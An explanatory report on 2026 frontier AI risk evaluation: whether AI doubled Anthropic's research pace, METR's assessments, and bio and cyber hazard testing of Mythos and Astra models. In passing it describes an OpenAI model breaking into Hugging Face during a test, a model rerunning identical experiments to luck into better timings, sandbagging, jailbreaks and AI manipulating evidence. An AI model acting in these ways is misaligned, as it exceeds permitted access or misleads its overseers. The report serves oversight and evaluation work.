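In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation and finds that researchers would have to be about four to nine times as productive. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and later ones take more work. A tenfold gain in this sense means much more than having ten times as many staff. She compares it to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

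Anthropic's own estimate in April was far higher. It thought that doubling the rate of progress through staff productivity would take a gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the one it observed. By autumn, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12-fold from internal models. Under the table's assumptions, that would make progress about 2.2 times as fast. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain, and the effect scales in the same way, a 12-fold gain would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The same survey answer can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how much progress relies on researchers' work and how much on computing power.

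It is also unclear how far to trust the survey answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for Anthropic to define "speed-up" more precisely and suggests that an outside party survey or interview the staff. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low at that point, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

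Records of work done are less subjective than surveys, but they are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, applied several economic models to this figure. All of them imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, both Cotra and Anthropic think that doubling progress would take much more than a twofold gain in output.

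### The August report and METR's review

By August the answer was much less clear. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic still rated the risk of the most serious harms as low, but had seen signs of acceleration in automated research. The company also had an unreleased model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than the best Mythos model at the time.

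According to Zinner, the public version of the August report put the acceleration shown by leading indicators (measures that change before the effects reach benchmark scores) at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

METR read a more detailed private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

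The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

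### METR's November assessment

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it free use of their models.

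METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement was again a slope ratio on the AECI. For the period since October 2025, the ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year had brought roughly two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

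When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 would presumably understate its real progress. The ratios alone don't show which explanation is right, so they can't establish whether the pace has doubled.

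In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI repeatedly improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with growth otherwise at the old rate. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9, and made a single jump a much less natural explanation.

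METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

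The 80% figure is a share of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would fall short of the doubling due to AI that Anthropic had in mind in April. Under its July policy, the company asks whether the overall pace has doubled and whether AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. METR's estimates come much closer to meeting that standard.

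Most of the case for these conclusions is not public. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Cotra notes that the redacted material included the reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to weigh it.

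The published ratio of 1.9 is compatible with a pace well below double the old one, and outsiders cannot see the additional evidence that METR relied on. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the August report, which is some reason to trust its judgement. Still, measurements by two groups of researchers are not independent when both use the same company's data.

### The determination of 10 November

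Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and US law requires companies to describe their risks to investors. The company had submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner compared the three versions.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met.

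It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. That wording is sensible because anyone who waits for benchmark scores to confirm an acceleration will learn of it only after the faster research has happened.

But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. It was also still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold implied.

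One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Zinner, the company wrote there that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff.

### Rating a model and rating a pace

These two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about how fast a company is moving from one model to the next and where that will lead. Measuring a rate of growth requires scores from more than one model.

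METR reached a similar pair of conclusions. In its observations from 23 September, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR's November assessment, which includes the same early version of the model under the name "Model 3 Early", nonetheless found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

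The two kinds of verdict also rely on different evidence. When Anthropic rated Mythos Preview in April, it relied mainly on watching the model do research. In one case, after making a program run faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, hoping that one would happen to record a better time. Behaviour like this is good evidence that a model can't yet take over a senior researcher's job, but weak evidence of how much faster a senior researcher works with the model's help. A company's research could speed up a great deal before any model could replace one of its senior researchers.

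Confusing the rate of growth with its acceleration can give false reassurance. In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". That is reassuring if the trend is slow, but if it is steepening, each new model can be in line with it while the company moves towards its threshold. Comparing each model only with the last one won't reveal this. Detecting it requires looking at the whole series, including models the company has not released.

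A rating for a named hazard is more like the verdict on Mythos 5.2. If a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, that remains true even if its developer never builds another model. But a rate of growth can change while existing models stay the same, because it also depends on the developer's staff, computing power and research methods.

A single developer's rate of improvement can also differ from the whole field's. A company that catches up with its rivals improves faster than it did before, while the best model in the world may be improving no faster than before. The AECI trend that Anthropic and METR used tracks Anthropic's models. Epoch's public index is a better measure of whether AI as a whole is advancing faster because it tracks the leading models of every developer, though it leaves out models that companies haven't released.

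## Named hazards: how they are defined and tested

An assessment of a named hazard ends with a statement about one model and one kind of harm, for example that a model can't yet help anyone design a new biological weapon. Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence for this, because the only complete test would be to build the weapon.

### From threat model to verdict

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview for known chemical and biological weapons illustrates the usual steps in defining and testing a hazard. The threat model is a person or small group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make and use such a weapon. The capability threshold is the ability to "significantly help" these people in a way that has serious potential for catastrophic damage.

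Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require some of the same knowledge and skill, such as answering hard questions about viruses. To learn whether a model's results are good enough to matter, they compare the model with human experts or run an uplift trial. Anthropic sets a mark for each test in advance and counts a score above it as notable. Each mark applies only to its own test, so a model can beat several marks without crossing the threshold.

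Finally, people weigh the evidence and decide. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs.

Anthropic measures uplift against a baseline of what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so small gains from one model to the next still count toward the total.

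### What a pass or a failure proves

A rule-out test for biological weapons might consist of basic questions about viruses. A model that can't answer them can't guide someone through making a virus. Correct answers don't show that it can, because the model may still lack many other abilities the task requires.

Other tests look for evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. They are much harder to pass, and passing means doing something close to the harm itself, such as breaking into a well-protected network.

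Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous ability, and an evaluator tests one model without knowing whether it has that ability.

| Kind of test | Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1% |
| Test for presence | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |
| Saturated test | 100% | 100% | 10% | – |

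Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 95 of them pass the rule-out test, along with 540 of the other 900. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 15% (95 of 635). A failure is very reassuring, because only 5 of the 365 models that fail are dangerous, or about 1%. With a test for presence, a pass is strong evidence of danger, while a failure changes the probability little. Once every model passes a test, its result provides no information.

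OpenAI's rating of its Astra model went through both stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached this level.

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model performed at its best and had the help an attacker would give it. Anthropic removed Mythos Preview's safeguards for many of the biology tests, gave it search tools and other software, and improved its instructions after studying its mistakes. It ran the automated tests on several versions of the model and reported the highest score. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists this among the risks OpenAI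 studies but does not yet know how to measure well.

### Three companies' lists

The thresholds below come from OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's July 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI uses two levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

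| Hazard | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives people with basic training meaningful help to make them | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Significantly helps people with basic training to make and use them |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | No separate threshold | Replaces the world-leading specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
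| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack alone | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | None |
| Automated AI research | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or progress about five times as fast | Substantially faster AI progress, or full automation of a research team at similar cost | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |
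| Manipulation | None | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | None |
| Misaligned systems | Under study, no threshold | Early-stage thresholds for reasoning that could undermine human control | Trusted systems with sensitive access that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage |

OpenAI tracks a hazard only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He objects that these criteria limit the framework to harms that someone has already named and can measure.

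None of the weapons or cyber thresholds contains a test score. Their key words, such as "significantly" and "severe", leave room for judgement, so two companies could disagree about identical results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to expected harm. To apply those, evaluators also have to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and how many would succeed.

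*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's new High cyber threshold vague. It objected to the word "automating" because AI could make human hackers far more effective, and therefore dangerous, well before it automated their work. It also said that the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but OpenAI's own model met that threshold less than a year and a half later.

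### What OpenAI changed in 2026

Most of OpenAI's visible changes in 2026 were to its safeguards rather than its list of hazards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Astra was approaching the Critical threshold, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

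The most specific change was in monitoring. OpenAI began running classifiers on everything its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. A better list of hazards would not have corrected that underestimate.

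OpenAI kept using the cyber thresholds after announcing the rewrite. When it rated Astra two weeks later, it applied the same two conditions for Critical that it had quoted on 7 August.

### A biological example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against both of its weapons thresholds in April 2026. The table shows the main tests, the mark Anthropic set for each, and the result.

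| Test | Weapons concerned | Mark | Result | Mark reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Known | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 | Yes |
| Virology questions with images | Known | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.574 | Yes |
| Uplift trial: writing a protocol | Known | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 | No |
| Expert rating of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Known | Median of at least 2 | 2 | Yes |
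| The same expert rating | New | At least a third of experts give a 4 | None did | No |
| Uplift trial: planning a catastrophe | New | One plan that owes much to the model and could credibly work | None | No |
| Biological sequence design | New | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people, then above the best of them | Above the 75th percentile only | First mark only |

The long virology tasks test whether an AI agent can work through a complex process from start to finish. The passing mark on the first task was 0.80. Mythos Preview passed with 0.81 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, failed with 0.79, although the two scores are practically the same.

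On the questions with images, the model scored 2.6 times the experts' average. This is less alarming than it sounds, because Opus 4.6 had also beaten the experts easily, with 0.483. The test is multiple choice, so a model can outscore virologists without being able to do their work.

The protocol trial measures the main concern more directly because it tests what people achieve with the model. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical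 failures.

These participants had far more training than the people in the threat model, so their failures are fairly reassuring. But a determined attacker could spend months on the problem instead of 16 hours. The groups were also small and worked under different conditions. People using an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using its successor, but they had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three.

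For the expert rating, more than a dozen specialists questioned the model about the whole course of an attack. A score of 2 meant it gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Only two biology experts gave it a 3, which meant the model was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Several of the specialists found the model most helpful on subjects they knew least about, though one pointed out that people are also worst at noticing errors outside their own field.

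In the second uplift trial, ten biologists with PhDs tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help. Independent graders found technical gaps in even the best plans. The model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without objecting. The graders judged the results similar to those of earlier models.

The model's strongest result for new weapons was on the sequence task, which involved predicting how well biological sequences would work and designing better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished data and had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Over eight attempts, the model's average was in the top quarter on both parts and above the 90th percentile on prediction. Anthropic treats this skill as necessary but far from sufficient for designing new agents, so a low score would have been much more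 informative than the high one.

### How Anthropic reached its two verdicts

For known weapons, the results were mixed. The model reached the marks for knowledge and expert opinion but not the one for what people could produce with its help. It also did worse than two earlier models on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident either way. It applied strong safeguards regardless, which made the verdict less important. The company says it analyses a threshold in less detail when the matching safeguards are already in place.

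Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, in strategic judgement, and in sorting promising hypotheses from poor ones. The evidence for these weaknesses comes mainly from what experts saw when they worked with the model, and no score in the table measures them directly.

The wording of the threshold was also a problem. In April it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it because they make almost any scientist more productive. It instead applied a stricter standard, which required a major change in what attackers can do, comparable to always having a world-leading expert available.

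The July policy adopts something close to that standard. The threshold is now whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. This is clearer and easier to test. But Anthropic chose the stricter reading in the same document where it cleared the model, and the literal reading would have led to a different verdict. An outside reviewer would want the wording settled before testing begins.

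### A cyber example: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Cyber evaluators can test for harm much more directly because they can build a realistic computer network, called a cyber range, and let a model attack it without hurting anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has built a series of cyber ranges. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes what happened on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI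 worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

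The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, though it could still fail sometimes. At a 78% success rate, it would win twelve times in a row only about once in twenty attempts (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Because all twelve runs were on the same network, they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on others.

The test conditions also limit what the result shows. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure capability, but the result therefore doesn't show what the public can do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both weaken the result as evidence of capability. In a well-defended company, staff and security software watch for intruders, and an attacker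 who sets off alarms may get locked out. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for triggering alerts.

### Does the result support "Critical"?

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human involvement. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

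Zero Energy is evidence for the second condition because the network was hardened, the models had to find their own way in, and they completed the whole attack alone. The evidence would be stronger if defenders had been trying to stop the attack and the setup error had not happened.

OpenAI's own testing is more relevant to the first condition. In assessments led by human experts, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. Both are real products, but two products are a small sample for a condition that requires "many" systems.

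AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both models. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra that rating in September, and gave it to GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch in November. AISI's finding is a valuable check because it built its own test, whereas METR had to rely on Anthropic's data to measure that company's acceleration. Together, the two sets of results make a good case for the rating, though neither shows how the models would do against an alert security team.

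### When models outgrow the tests

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. The test took five months to build, and the Astra models solved it on their first try. Because it has one main outcome, scores jumped from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to perfect for the next model. The test can now show how much more capable a later model is only through time and cost.

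Saturation is the main technical weakness of hazard testing. Evaluators design proxy tasks to be easier than the harm they stand for, so a model usually masters the tasks before anyone knows whether it can cause the harm. At that point, its scores are no longer evidence that it can't cause the harm, but they don't show that it can.

In cybersecurity, evaluators can often build a harder test when a model reaches the top score on an existing one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

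Some hard tests also remain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. The labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for an AI, so the "Elite" label is no reason to expect those challenges to stay unsolved for long. Astra scored zero on the Elite challenges, which shows that a model can be rated Critical and still fail a harder test of the same hazard.

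Biological hazards are harder to test because evaluators can't ask a model to make a real weapon, and more realistic substitutes are slow and expensive. The 28 people in the three most recent groups of Anthropic's protocol trial had up to 448 hours of working time in total, and the groups were still small. Even a perfect protocol would not have shown that anyone could carry it out. Anthropic is supporting longer studies of how much factors such as laboratory skill matter.

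The evidence is becoming more subjective. Anthropic omitted every biology test that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated from its April report, and it now relies more on people's opinions. Those opinions may well be right, but outsiders can check test scores much more easily.

### Arguments in place of fixed levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic used its tests to decide which AI Safety Level, or set of required safeguards, a model needed. This requires tests that can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the Mythos Preview tests could not show this for known weapons.

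Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, kept capability thresholds but stopped assigning levels to them. The company explained that it could no longer specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. It now recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold "make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. For known weapons, the argument must cover both people who use the company's products and people who steal the model.

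Such an argument can combine several kinds of evidence, which helps when tests saturate. For sabotage by a misaligned system, Anthropic expects the first arguments to be fairly simple and to rely mostly on what the models can't do. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on monitoring, restricted access, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. At the highest threshold, they also have to consider that an AI system may have manipulated the evidence.

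OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company described full safety cases as a goal and doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of those industries. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

It is hard to decide when an argument is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In 2025, the LessWrong commentary had similarly found it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's framework required from safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also addresses its recommendations to the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

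Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised a different concern in Time magazine when the new policy came out. He thought the change was understandable, but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Someone must eventually announce that a model has reached a fixed threshold, whereas an argument can be revised slightly for each new model, and every revision may look reasonable.

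Fixed levels would not have solved Anthropic's problem in April, because a company can't use a level as a warning if it can't tell whether a model has passed it. But the new approach depends heavily on who judges the arguments. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, its policy provides for outside review of some risk reports, but the company writes the argument and makes the final decision.

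## Does danger rise in step with overall capability?

The assumption that danger rises with overall capability has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that models with higher overall scores tend to score higher on tests for named hazards. The strong form is that overall scores predict when a hazard will arrive, such as when a model will first be able to break into a well-protected network on its own.

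The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. Suppose overall scores and hazard scores correlate at 0.87 across a group of models. Knowing a model's overall score would then reduce uncertainty about its hazard score by only about half (√(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.49). If the typical spread of hazard scores in the group equals two years of progress, predictions based on overall scores would typically be off by about a year.

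### Correlations across models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of about that size in *Safetywashing*, which examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They used principal components analysis on the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics problems and common-sense questions, to find the one dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then compared the ranking of models by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

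One of the benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. Accuracy on it correlated with the capabilities score at 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. The published figures are negative because the researchers scored a wrong answer as safer. Accuracy correlated about as strongly with training compute. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at an average of 67.5%, though a single test usually correlates more strongly with a composite score than with another single test.

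This is good evidence for the weak form, but it concerns knowledge, and a model that knows a lot in general will also know a lot about viruses. The models also ranged in size from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that, and almost any two abilities would correlate across such a wide range. The correlation among the few leading models of a given month could be much lower.

Correlations also tend to be lower for what models do than for what they know, so overall capability is a poor guide to propensity even where it predicts dangerous knowledge well. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with correlations from −28% to −43% on three tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose to use dangerous tools, finds a correlation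 of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and a popular ranking of general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the top models in that ranking, was also among the models that used the tools most readily.

*FUSE* (2026) reports that, across 12 models, hazardous knowledge itself correlated at 0.56 with how well a model resisted harmful requests and at 0.47 with how severe its harmful answers were. Neither figure is reliable, because with 12 models a correlation has to reach about 0.57 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

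Small samples have misled researchers in this area. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether the actions were unsafe. With nine models, the share of safe records that a model left unflagged correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. Another R-Judge measure, the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Researchers could therefore use the same data to argue that safety scores follow capability or that they don't, depending on which measure they chose.

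### Growth rates in separate fields

The strong form of the claim is about timing, so a better test is whether dangerous abilities grow at the same rate as general ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, mostly from published scores. In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, roughly two years behind the other fields, but were growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

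None of the nine benchmarks tested a dangerous capability. METR listed two that do, one on exploiting software flaws and one on laboratory protocols, among the experiments it might try later. For hacking, other researchers have since filled the gap. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, did a similar study with ten professional security experts, which The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises. The UK's AI Security Institute reports its own estimates in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

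| Source | Tasks | Doubling time | Example of a horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cyber | About 5 months | 6 minutes at 50% success (best models of mid-2025) |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months since 2024 | About 3 hours at 50% success (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes at 80% success (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| METR, as AISI calculates it | Software | 4.2 months since late 2024 | Just over 1 hour at 80% success (Claude Opus 4.6) |

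The growth rates are close, which is the best evidence that hacking ability has kept pace with general ability. The horizons themselves are much less consistent. At Peters's rate, a horizon of 6 minutes in July 2025 would have reached about 16 minutes by February 2026, when the two models in the Lyptus row came out. Lyptus found about 3 hours, roughly 11 times as long. Differences in tasks and test conditions probably explain most of that gap.

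To forecast when a hazard will arrive, we need to know the level of capability as well as its growth rate. If capability doubles every five months, a tenfold error in the level moves the forecast by about 17 months.

The rates are also less settled than they appear in the table. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and three months later it lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Going from one-hour to 16-hour tasks takes four doublings, or 32 months at the first rate and 19 at the second. Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed far above the newer trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the tasks could no longer measure its horizon.

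AISI says its cybersecurity evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well AI's hacking abilities will work against defended systems in the real world. If a trend in hacking tasks can't predict when AI will reach a hacking threshold, a trend that averages hacking with mathematics and other skills is unlikely to do better.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

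Mythos Preview allows a more direct test because analysts have compared it with both a cyber trend and an overall trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using an adapted version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw, and only one focuses on defence.

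Epoch had to correct some of the scores. In ExploitGym, for instance, a model gets a description of a real flaw and has to use that flaw to run its own code on the target. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the 898 flaws allow this, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

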